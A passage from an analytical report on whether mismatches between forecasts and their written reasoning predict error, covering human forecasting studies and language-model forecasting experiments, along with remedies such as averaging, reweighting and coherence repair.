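When the threshold was set at the outside forecast, all three averages moved closer to that forecast. Gorur and colleagues concluded that enforcing coherence improves accuracy, given a suitable threshold. With the neutral threshold of 50%, the England average moved slightly away from the outside forecast, and the Labour average moved by less than one point.

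The better-looking results are partly circular, because the outside forecast was used both to filter people and to judge the accuracy of those who remained. On the Labour question, that forecast was 95%. People whose votes favoured a Labour majority stayed in only if they forecast more than 95%, so every remaining supporter was within five points of the outside forecast. People whose votes went against a Labour majority stayed in with any forecast below 95%. The six people left averaged 63%, so at least two of them must have been from this second group. The filter had removed nearly everyone, including any supporters with sensible forecasts of 80% or 90%.

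Averages of six people are also very unstable, and Gorur and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. They write that the filter's stricter setting removed six people from the Nvidia question, but their table shows that six remained, so the filter removed 32.

A market price is a reasonable substitute for the outcome while a question is open, but all three questions have since closed. England lost the final to Spain. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in Parliament but only about a third of the votes, so the answer was yes if "50% majority" meant more than half the seats. The market price of 95% makes sense only under that reading.

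The Nvidia question is harder to settle. As worded in the paper, it asked whether Nvidia would become the world's most profitable company before the end of September 2024. It did not, as Nvidia earned $16.6 billion in the quarter that ended in July, while Apple earned $21.4 billion in the quarter that ended in June. But Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company by market value on 18 June, and the researchers took the 80% from Metaculus the next day. That figure is hard to explain as a forecast about profits. The Metaculus question may have been about market value, in which case its answer was yes and the festival question was either badly worded or compared with the wrong benchmark.

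The Brier scores of the averages show how much depends on this:

| Question and outcome | Everyone | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: no | 0.145 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| Labour: yes | 0.155 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Nvidia, by profit: no | 0.358 | 0.424 | 0.593 |
| Nvidia, by market value: yes | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.053 |

At the stricter setting, filtering moved the England and Labour averages slightly closer to the actual outcomes. If the Nvidia question was about profit, filtering moved that average a long way in the wrong direction, and the mean score for the three questions worsened from 0.219 to 0.283. If it was about market value, the mean score improved from 0.154 to 0.103. Because the result depends on how one question is read, the experiment is very weak evidence either way.

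### The tone of official forecasts

Economic forecasters usually publish a number, such as growth of 2% next year, with several pages of commentary. The commentary can be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the number. Researchers have tested whether the commentary's tone helps predict the size and direction of the forecast's error.

The best-known work concerns the Greenbook, a forecast that the staff of the US Federal Reserve prepared for meetings of its interest-rate committee. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2023), in *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts*, measured how optimistic or pessimistic each text was and compared this "Tonality" with later errors in the numbers. Tonality predicted errors in the forecasts of both economic growth and unemployment, up to four quarters ahead, which suggests that the numbers did not reflect everything in the text. After more favourable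 texts, the economy tended to do better than the numbers had implied. Tonality also predicted the errors of private forecasters, who could not have read the Greenbook at the time because the Federal Reserve keeps it confidential for about five years.

Suppose the staff forecast 2% growth twice, once with gloomy commentary and once with cheerful commentary. The findings suggest that growth would tend to be lower after the gloomy commentary. They therefore suggest adjusting the number towards the commentary, whereas the tournament results did not suggest which way to adjust it. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Power of Narratives in Economic Forecasts* (2020), tone was most informative when uncertainty was high and the numbers already pointed to weak growth.

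However, a gloomy tone doesn't imply a specific growth rate, such as 1.3%, so the method can't identify a particular Greenbook that contradicts itself. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2018) reported in *What's the Story?*, the first version of the study, that the text and the numbers usually moved together. A gloomy text agrees with a forecast of weak growth, but the forecast may still be too high. Tone can therefore predict errors even when every forecast agrees with its commentary.

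The number and the text may also describe different things. If the staff think 2% growth is the most likely result but that a recession is more likely than a boom, they can reasonably forecast 2% and write gloomy commentary. Growth will then average less than 2% over many such forecasts, and tone will predict the errors, although neither the number nor the text is a mistake. Lowering the 2% would help a reader who needs the average outcome, but not one who needs the most likely outcome.

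German forecasts show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Inefficient Forecast Narratives*, Foltas used the language model BERT to predict whether consumption forecasts would turn out too high or too low, based on 19,300 individual paragraphs from reports on the German economy published between 1998 and 2021. On paragraphs set aside for testing, the predictions had a modest but highly significant correlation with the actual direction of the error. The correlation was substantially higher for the 12.8% of paragraphs where the model gave its answer a probability of at least 85%. Most paragraphs are therefore a poor reason to adjust a forecast, and anyone using the text this way has to find the few that strongly indicate the direction of the error.

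## Whether mismatches predict error in language-model forecasts

In the one direct test so far, language models were wrong more often when their forecasts went against their own arguments. But most of those forecasts were still right, and the mix of questions could explain much of the difference. The test used small models from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect.

### The Good Judgment Open experiment

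Gorur and colleagues collected 595 questions from Good Judgment Open and turned each possible answer into a true-or-false claim, for a total of 2,923 claims. For example, a question about which of five candidates will win an election becomes five claims.

Four models forecast every claim. In separate requests, each model also wrote one argument for the claim and one against it, and rated both. Gorur and colleagues put the ratings into the DF-QuAD formula and kept only the forecasts that fell on the same side of 50% as the result. With one argument on each side, the result depends only on which argument has the higher rating.

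| Model | All forecasts: correct | Kept | Kept: correct | Rejected | Rejected: correct | All, if rejected ones are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 1,716 | 80% | 1,207 | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 1,294 | 82% | 1,629 | 69% | 53% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 1,693 | 78% | 1,230 | 71% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 1,621 | 80% | 1,302 | 73% | 56% |

The paper does not give the last three columns, but they can be calculated from the others. GPT-4o-mini got 69% of 2,923 forecasts right, or about 2,017. It got 80% of the 1,716 kept forecasts right, or about 1,373. That leaves 644 correct forecasts among the 1,207 rejected ones, or 53%. The published percentages are rounded, so the derived accuracies could be off by up to two points.

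For all four models, the rejected forecasts were less accurate than the kept ones. But they were still right more than half the time, so reversing them would have lowered overall accuracy, from 75% to 53% for Llama 3. Reversing a rejected forecast gives the answer its arguments support, so the last column is also roughly the accuracy of the arguments by themselves, which was lower than that of the models' numerical forecasts.

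Gorur and colleagues repeated the test with several arguments on each side, and the pattern changed a good deal:

| Model | Kept | Kept: correct | Rejected: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,922 | 73% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,064 | 79% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1,668 | 75% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,280 | 81% | 63% |

The two tests used the same forecasts from each model and differed only in the arguments. The gap between kept and rejected forecasts shrank from 27 points to 12 for GPT-4o-mini, grew from 7 to 18 for Mistral, and disappeared for Mixtral. This kind of mismatch therefore depends partly on how many arguments the researcher asks for.

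### Other reasons for the higher accuracy

If each question had one right answer, at most 595 of the 2,923 claims (about 20%) were true. Someone who answered "no" to every claim would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, more often than any of the four models before filtering and about as often as they were after it.

Keeping only the forecasts that agree with their arguments can raise accuracy on a set of mostly false claims, even if the forecasts are random. Suppose a model answers "no" at random to 80% of claims, and its arguments independently favour "no" 80% of the time. If 80% of the claims are false, the forecasts are right 68% of the time. Filtering raises that to 76%, because most of the agreements are on "no", which is usually correct. The rejected forecasts are right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 69% overall, 80% for kept forecasts and 53% for rejected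 ones, so its large improvement could come mostly from this effect. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare kept and rejected forecasts separately for "yes" and "no".

Gorur and colleagues also did not compare their filter with simply dropping unconfident forecasts. A well-calibrated model that gives the likelier side 60% in half its forecasts and 90% in the other half is right 75% of the time. Dropping the 60% forecasts raises its accuracy to 90% without any check of the arguments. Forecasts near 50% are also the most likely to fall on the opposite side from their arguments by chance. The coherence filter may therefore have mainly removed unconfident forecasts, which could be identified more simply from their probabilities alone.

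Another difficulty is that the model gave its probability in one request and wrote the arguments in others, so the arguments were not the reasons for the forecasts. A mismatch meant that two of the model's answers disagreed. This is a useful sign of the model's uncertainty about the claim, but it differs from a rationale that contradicts the number beside it.

Separate requests may also explain why the filter rejected so many forecasts, between 41% and 56% of each model's with one argument on each side. Mismatch rates are far lower when researchers compare an answer with the reasoning that came with it. *Beg to Differ* (2025) examined reasoning and answers in several languages, and even its highest mismatch rates for correct answers were modest. In one set of public-relations questions, for example, the reasoning failed to support 8.75% of the correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

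Ties may have added to the rejections. If a model rates both arguments 0.8, the formula returns exactly 50%, and only a forecast very close to 50% passes. A forecast of 20% then fails even though the arguments don't favour either side. Models often give round numbers, so ties could be common, though less so with several arguments on each side. With one argument per side, 44% of Llama 3's forecasts passed, compared with 71% when there were more. Gorur and colleagues do not report the number of ties.

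### Evidence from stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on stronger models. The closest substitute is in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each forecast's probabilities followed from its written reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means every probability can be derived from the evidence and weights in the text, while a 2 means the probabilities seem largely disconnected from the evidence.

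| Model | How well the forecast follows (1–5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 | 0.193 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 2.59 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.37 | 0.219 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.14 | 0.208 |

Models with higher ratings for the link between reasoning and number tended to forecast better. Across the eleven model versions with both figures, the correlation between rating and Brier score is about −0.85. But the three weakest models, GPT-4o and the two Llama models, account for most of it. Without them, the correlation is about −0.33, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight models. The ratings for choice of sources also have a correlation of about −0.85 with the Brier score, so the pattern is not specific to the link between reasoning and number, and reflects the fact that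 better models do most things better.

A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast contradicts its reasons. A model also loses points if it writes a sound paragraph and then gives 35% without explaining the figure. When people rated 170 of the forecasts on the same scale, their scores differed from Claude's by 0.37 points on average. The ratings are therefore reasonably reliable, but they measure how well a forecast is explained. Asking models for fuller, more structured reasoning made no significant difference to their Brier scores.

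Similar reasons can support different forecasts. Before Real Madrid played Al Hilal in June 2025, the betting market gave Madrid about a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o cited Madrid's injuries and new coach and lowered that to 70%, with 20% for a draw. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the same problems, but judged that Al Hilal's missing striker mattered more and raised Madrid's chance to 79%, with 13% for a draw. The match ended 1–1, so GPT-4o's forecast was somewhat better. Both forecasts matched their reasons, so a check for mismatches would not have distinguished them.

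In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 1,417 events from late 2025. The models could use only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, and found serious reasoning errors in 24. One recurring error was to work out a very good forecast and then fall back on a more conservative prior, which is a size mismatch if the final number is less certain than the argument.

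Liptay and colleagues do not say how many of the 24 errors were of this type. The experts also read only forecasts that had scored badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a more accurate system, so the same retreat might be just as common among good forecasts, where it would often go unnoticed or even help.

The most common errors were misjudging what leaders want and whether they will do what they say. In one case, the agent was asked whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would declare a national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. It put the probability at 72%, and at 75% on a second run. Its main evidence was the union president's threat that the next phase would be total. Instead, the union suspended its ongoing warning strike and signed an agreement with the government on 23 December.

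That forecast agrees with its rationale. The agent mistakenly treated a bargaining threat as a commitment, although the president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide. The more accurate system gave 30%, partly because talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The agent's Brier score was 0.52 and the other system's was 0.09, but a reader could not have used the agreement between text and number to tell which forecast to trust.

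Misleading evidence can produce the same kind of error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and added a misleading passage to some of the questions. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the models' wrong answers still followed from their reasoning.

For strong models, false memories may be a better warning sign. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the outcomes of past events and to forecast similar future ones. Forecasts were worst where a model had confidently misremembered the most similar past events. Misremembering all ten of the most similar events, rather than partly remembering them, was associated with a 0.20 increase in the forecast's squared error. Failing to remember any of the ten was associated with an increase of only 0.07.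 Bhaskara and colleagues had another model check the facts in the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning supported the forecast, so their study can't show whether mismatches would also have helped predict error.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

A model's later actions can also contradict its forecast. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their beliefs about open Metaculus questions. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

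Whether a bet contradicts a forecast depends on the market price, not on whether the forecast is above 50%. Suppose a model gives the bus strike a 30% chance and the market price implies 20%. A contract that pays $1 if there is a strike costs 20 cents but is worth 30 cents by the model's estimate, so the model should bet on a strike even though its forecast is below 50%. How much it should bet depends on the goal. To maximise expected winnings, it should stake everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a common goal for bettors who want to avoid ruin, it should stake (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 12.5%, of its money.

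No model bet on the side its belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini bet on the wrong side in most cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero. Most of the models could calculate the right bet for a simple coin toss, so poor arithmetic does not fully explain these errors. The direction of their bets was also fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 85–90% between the two goals.

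Deference to the market doesn't explain these results. A model that lowers its estimate of a strike from 30% towards a market price of 20% still has a reason to bet on the strike until it reaches 20%. Deference could therefore justify a smaller bet, but not a bet against the strike. Some bets that contradict the model's estimate may involve estimates so close to the price that a slight change would favour the other side. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also raises the possibility that an agent weighs its expected gain against a default way of behaving. For instance, a model that habitually backs the more likely outcome would bet against a strike it considered 30% likely, whatever the price.

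More accurate models were not reliably more consistent in their bets, and in some cases better-calibrated models were less consistent. Such contradictions are therefore a poor way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Other studies disagree about whether writing down a forecast first helps a model act on it. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents in a simulated market stated the return they expected and then traded. They followed their forecasts closely, more so than human investors usually do. The study's explanation is that the forecast becomes part of the text the model reads when it decides what to trade. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a gap between belief and action in games even when the model had already stated its belief.

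Poor trading results are weaker evidence of contradiction than they look, because bets that follow a forecast exactly can still lose money. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) notes that models with good probability scores often fail to trade profitably, and proposes using fixed rules to place the bets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example where the true chance of an event is 60% and the market price is 50%. A forecast of 45% has a better (lower) expected Brier score than one of 90%, at 0.26 compared with 0.33. Yet the first forecaster bets against the event and can expect to lose 10 cents per contract, while the second bets on it and can expect to gain 10 cents.

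Pal and colleagues also found a case where the probability implied by a model's other answers was better than the one it gave directly. They showed the models some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the extra measurements would be if the patient did or didn't have the disease. They used Bayes' rule to turn those answers into an updated probability and compared it with the model's own update.

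The mean squared gap between the model's own probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a difference of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. For six of the seven models, the calculated probability predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own. Even the estimate from before the model saw the extra measurements was better. But on Good Judgment Open, following the arguments instead of the number would have made the forecasts worse, so neither side of a mismatch is reliably better. The diabetes models, however, did not write out any reasoning. They answered only T or F, and the researchers derived probabilities from how strongly each model favoured each letter.

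### The effect of the last line

Many rationales end by stating the answer, and small models can follow that line even when everything before it points elsewhere. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school maths problems together with a completed solution and asked for the answer. The steps of the solution were either right or wrong, and so was the final line, such as "The answer is 24." The table gives the share of correct answers for each combination:

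| Steps | Final line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Wrong steps had little effect on the answers when the final line was right, but correct steps prevented only some of the errors caused by a wrong final line. The 8B model copied the wrong final line 65% of the time, even though it had been given a correct solution.

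In another test, Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% when that third included the answer, but only from 96% to 92% when he had removed the answer line. The steps in the last third therefore mattered much less than the answer.

The effect almost disappeared in larger models. These are the results when the steps were right and the final line was wrong:

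| Model | Gave the right answer | Copied the wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94% | 1% |

The formats and number of problems varied between models, so small differences mean little, but the drop between 7B and 32B is too large to be an accident. A 2026 frontier model is probably much less vulnerable than the small models developers often use for cheap, routine steps.

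The problem could affect forecasts in systems where one request writes the reasoning and another turns it into a probability. Suppose the first request produces a long argument that a strike is likely but ends it, by mistake, with "so I put the chance at 30%". A small model handling the second request may enter 30% despite the conflict. The forecast then matches the last line of the rationale but contradicts the rest, and anyone who reads only the conclusion will find no mismatch. Masking the final figure at first avoids this.

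Garcia's experiments concern how models read a finished solution. When models wrote their own solutions, they rarely settled on the answer early. Arithmetic also differs from forecasting, because the steps of a sum determine the answer, while considerations about a strike are compatible with a range of probabilities. The results make it plausible that final lines cause some mismatches in forecasts, but they don't show how many.

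### No counts from forecasting tournaments

No forecasting tournament for bots appears to have published a count of mismatches. Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 tournament and compared their accuracy with that of professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), an overview of eleven analyses of such bots, also covers accuracy and what makes a good bot. Prophet Arena comes closest with ratings from 1 to 5, but an average of 3.5 could come from a few flat contradictions or from many forecasts with slightly unclear explanations.

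A count of mismatches would also need to account for how bots produce their forecasts. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit a combined figure. Suppose the five runs give 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%, and the bot submits the median, 20%. If it publishes the reasoning from the 70% run, readers will see a direction mismatch, even though each run's reasoning may have matched its own number.

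Separate runs of the same bot often disagree on hard questions. Liptay and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 75 of them the runs fell on both sides of 50%. Any combined forecast on those questions would contradict at least one of the runs. Combining runs usually improves accuracy, so mismatches that arise this way might even be associated with better forecasts. A count of mismatches should therefore compare each rationale with the forecast from the same run, before the bot combines the forecasts.

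Scoring the rationales would be manageable. If every bot in the spring tournament had answered every question with a rationale, there would be about 51,000 to score, slightly fewer than the number of human rationales GPT-4o scored from the ACE tournament. Researchers could then compare a bot's matched forecasts with its mismatched ones that were equally confident and equally far from the crowd. This would also show whether the result from Good Judgment Open holds for models that forecast well.

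## What to do with a forecast that shows a mismatch

Someone who finds a mismatch can correct the number, return the forecast to its author, ask for a new forecast, give the forecast less weight in an average, or drop it. Correcting an obvious slip is quick and loses no information. Dropping a forecast is also easy, but it discards whatever the author knew, and that knowledge may be why the number differs from the text.

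The evidence for most of these options is indirect. Gorur and colleagues tried dropping forecasts that contradicted their arguments, but nobody appears to have sent mismatched forecasts back to the forecasters and measured whether the new ones were better. Researchers have tested the other remedies mainly on forecasts in general rather than on mismatched ones.

The first step is to confirm the mismatch with a second reader or a differently worded prompt. GPT-4o flagged a mismatch in almost every rationale when the prompt asked only about mismatches, and acting on such flags would do more harm than good.

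### Correcting a transcription error

An organiser can safely correct a number only when the rationale makes clear which number the forecaster meant, as when a forecaster writes "one in twenty" and enters 95%. The best time to catch this is before submission, when the website can display the question "You entered 95%, so you think a strike is very likely. Is that right?" After submission, the organiser can message the forecaster to check. If the forecaster doesn't reply, the organiser can use 5% in the group's average and keep the 95% on record, since a tournament normally has to score what people entered.

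Reversing a forecast changes q to 1 − q, so 95% becomes 5%. This improves the expected Brier score by (2q − 1)(1 − 2p), where p is the true chance. Reversing a 95% forecast therefore improves the expected score by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the true chance is 5%, and worsens it by the same amount if the true chance is 95%.

Vague wording doesn't give the organiser enough information to correct a forecast. If a forecaster writes "unlikely" beside a forecast of 70%, they might have meant 30%, but they could equally have meant 15%. The organiser also shouldn't reverse every forecast that points the opposite way from its written reasons, because most of the forecasts that contradicted their arguments in the Good Judgment Open experiment were right.

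### Returning the forecast to its author

The organiser should point out the conflict without suggesting whether the number or the reasons are wrong, and ask the forecaster for their current number. Then asking why that number might be wrong sometimes improves its accuracy, while asking for a justification probably does little.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested both requests on general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. They tended to be overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied.

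In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. This made their probabilities much more realistic, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they had given at least a 90% chance.

The second experiment tested the two kinds of reason separately, with 200 people. Everyone chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. Writing a reason for the chosen answer had no effect, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it significantly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often people were right. Writing one of each improved calibration slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues noticed that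 people in this group often wrote an objection that merely qualified their supporting reason. Another 44 people wrote both reasons before choosing an answer, but this didn't help.

The gains in the second experiment were small. Across all three groups, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration fell from about 0.015 to 0.011. People also found it hard to write a contrary reason. Of the 66 who had to, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

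When a forecast shows a direction mismatch, asking for another reason it might be wrong would add little. The forecaster who gave the bus strike 20% had already written three reasons against that number. She should first settle on a number and then write the best reason it might be wrong. If she moves to 70%, that will be a reason to expect no strike, which the original text lacked.

Considering contrary reasons may not make people any better at judging what they know. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, list it among the few remedies that have worked against overconfidence, but suspect that people simply take such remedies as a hint about which way to move the number. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two similar explanations: people may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain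 and move toward the middle.

If that is how the method works, it helps only people who were already too confident. Someone who forecasts 20% when the true chance is 10%, and then moves up to 30%, raises the penalty in their expected Brier score from 0.01 to 0.04. The method also didn't improve the calibration of some lawyers who had to give reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a real case. Asking for contrary reasons is therefore most worthwhile when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

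Prompts for language models now include similar requests. The forecasting prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) tells the model to ask what would have to be true for its forecast to be wrong. A prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tells the model to argue forcefully for a high probability, then attack every argument it made. This resembles the request for one reason of each kind, which helped people little, but a mild qualification would not satisfy an instruction to attack every argument.

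### Asking for a fresh forecast

Making a new forecast takes more work than asking the forecaster about the mismatch, because someone has to redo the research. A language model can do this easily. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast each question ten times from scratch, and averaging the ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6% compared with a single run.

Telling the same agent to continue its research is less reliable. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked how two trained agents' forecasts changed as they worked through 229 questions. One agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160. The other's worsened from 0.176 to 0.183, while its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. If an agent's forecast contradicts its reasons, further research might therefore make it more confident in whichever of the two is wrong.

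Rerunning the forecast may produce the same argument again. To prevent this, one prompt in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows the model its earlier reasoning and forbids it to use the same points. But this rules out the best evidence for the second forecast if the first one already used it.

Averaging the fresh forecast with the original is usually better than replacing the original. If the original is 20% and the fresh one is 60%, their average is 40%. Whatever the outcome, the average's Brier score is better than the mean of the two forecasts' scores by the square of half the gap, here 0.2² = 0.04. Replacing the original does better only if the fresh forecast is clearly more accurate, and a mismatch is weak evidence of that.

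### Giving it less weight or dropping it

When many people forecast the same question, the organiser can reduce the influence of a doubtful forecast on the group's result. Karvetski and colleagues tested a version of this on data from the ACE tournament. For each question that received at least thirty forecasts within two weeks of opening, they calculated the mean and median of the first thirty. They then kept only the best twenty or ten by some measure of quality and checked whether the Brier score improved.

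One measure was a composite score for each individual rationale, based on GPT-4o's ratings of its reasoning. This score had been the best predictor of which individual forecasts would be accurate, but using it to select forecasts barely improved the group's result, especially when that result was the median.

Selecting people worked better, with the clearest gains coming from keeping the forecasters who were most accurate in the previous season, or those whose rationales scored best on average over the current one. The current season's average includes rationales written after the forecast in question, so an organiser using the second method early in the season would have fewer rationales to judge by.

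The median explains much of the difference. Suppose five people forecast the bus strike at 20%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the 20% belongs to the author whose text argued for a strike:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five forecasts | 58% | 65% |
| The 20% becomes 1% | 54.2% | 65% |
| Without the 20% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The median is the middle forecast, so it doesn't depend on how far the lowest forecast is below the others. Dropping the 20% forecast raises the mean by 9.5 points but the median by only 2.5. Rationale scores mainly identify the worst forecasts, and many of those already have little effect on the median.

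The median does not always protect against a mismatched forecast. If the 65% forecast were the mismatched one, with written reasons that implied 10%, it would itself be the median. Several bad forecasts on the same side would also pull the median towards them. And the median discounts a well-informed outlier as much as a careless one.

Karvetski and colleagues removed a third or two-thirds of the forecasts on each question, using a score based only partly on alignment. Their test therefore doesn't show what would happen if an organiser removed only the two or three forecasts in thirty with a confirmed mismatch. It does suggest that the gain would be small if the organiser already uses a median, and that repeated mismatches are a better reason than a single one to give a forecaster less weight. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to collecting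 estimates from experts, recommends asking for written reasons partly because they help to interpret outliers. That is a good reason to read a strange forecast before removing it.

### Enforcing agreement across related questions

Organisers can sometimes compare a suspect forecast with the same person's answers to related questions. If the answers are inconsistent with each other, at least one of them is wrong, and organisers can adjust them all until they are consistent.

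The simplest adjustment is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. For the forecaster who gave a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, that means setting both to 45%. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) proves that this kind of adjustment never worsens the total Brier score of the set, whatever the outcome. If the candidate wins by 10%, for example, the total falls from 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 to 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605.

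The guarantee covers only the total. In that example, the first forecast improves, but the second gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.3025. Someone who cares about one question can lose accuracy on it by making the whole set coherent.

Predd and colleagues applied the method to five groups, including business students who forecast share prices and Houston homeowners who answered questions about property and pollution. Each person judged 34 events, most of them combinations such as "A and B". Making each person's answers coherent improved the average Brier score in all five groups, from 0.309 to 0.273 for the students and from 0.318 to 0.257 for the homeowners. Fitting the whole group's answers together improved the scores further, to 0.245 for the students and 0.220 for the homeowners. The original scores left a lot of room for improvement, since answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

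An organiser can also give more weight to forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which more coherent judges were more accurate. Making the probabilities coherent always improved accuracy, but the benefit of giving coherent judges more weight varied with the method. That benefit was also larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. An organiser who gives a forecaster less weight because of mismatches on economic questions should therefore expect less benefit from applying that weight to election questions.

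For language models, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also measured incoherence as a guaranteed betting profit. Their arbitrage measure assumes a market that charges more and more as a trader pushes a price towards 0 or 1. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

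The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. If a model gives a strike 50% and no strike 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the threshold for failing the check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is about 0.057, because an error of that size matters more near 0% or 100%.

They compared this measure with the Brier scores of about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. Across ten kinds of check, less coherent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The check on opposites was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the correlation exists because better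 models are both more coherent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then used the measure to repair forecasts. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its original forecast with the one that the profit-seeking trader would set. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, but neither their coherence on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. The trader's guaranteed profit means that the whole set of forecasts gets a better total score on a logarithmic scale, but, as with the Brier score, the one forecast the system returns may not score better.

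Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. Their system generates questions related to the original, has GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately, and gives all the probabilities and rationales to a smaller model trained to produce a revised set. The training rewards accuracy and coherence and discourages large changes. They tested it on 1,587 questions and compared it with simpler methods:

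| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten fresh runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the set coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers without the rationales | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model without the rationales | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model without the reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% |
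| Trained model given ten runs of the same question | −8.9% | −58% |

Forecasts are incoherent here if exactly one of the outcomes must happen but their probabilities don't add up to 100%. Two of the methods removed incoherence completely, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The full system improved both accuracy and coherence. Its accuracy was about the same without the reward for coherence, and also when the model was given ten rationales for a single question instead of rationales for related questions. The improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing the rationales, with coherence as a separate benefit.

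The full system was not significantly more accurate than the average of ten fresh runs (p = 0.21). Averaging needs no training or related questions, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants a more accurate number. People who have to publish forecasts for several related questions have more reason to reconcile them.

### One flagged forecast, step by step

The 20% forecast of a bus strike, in the group of five, could go through these steps:

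1. **Confirm the mismatch.** Two readers who can't see the number estimate that the text implies 65% and 70%. The forecast is far below both.
2. **Look for a slip.** Reversing 20% gives 80%, but the text only calls a strike "more likely than not" and gives no figure. The organiser leaves the number alone.
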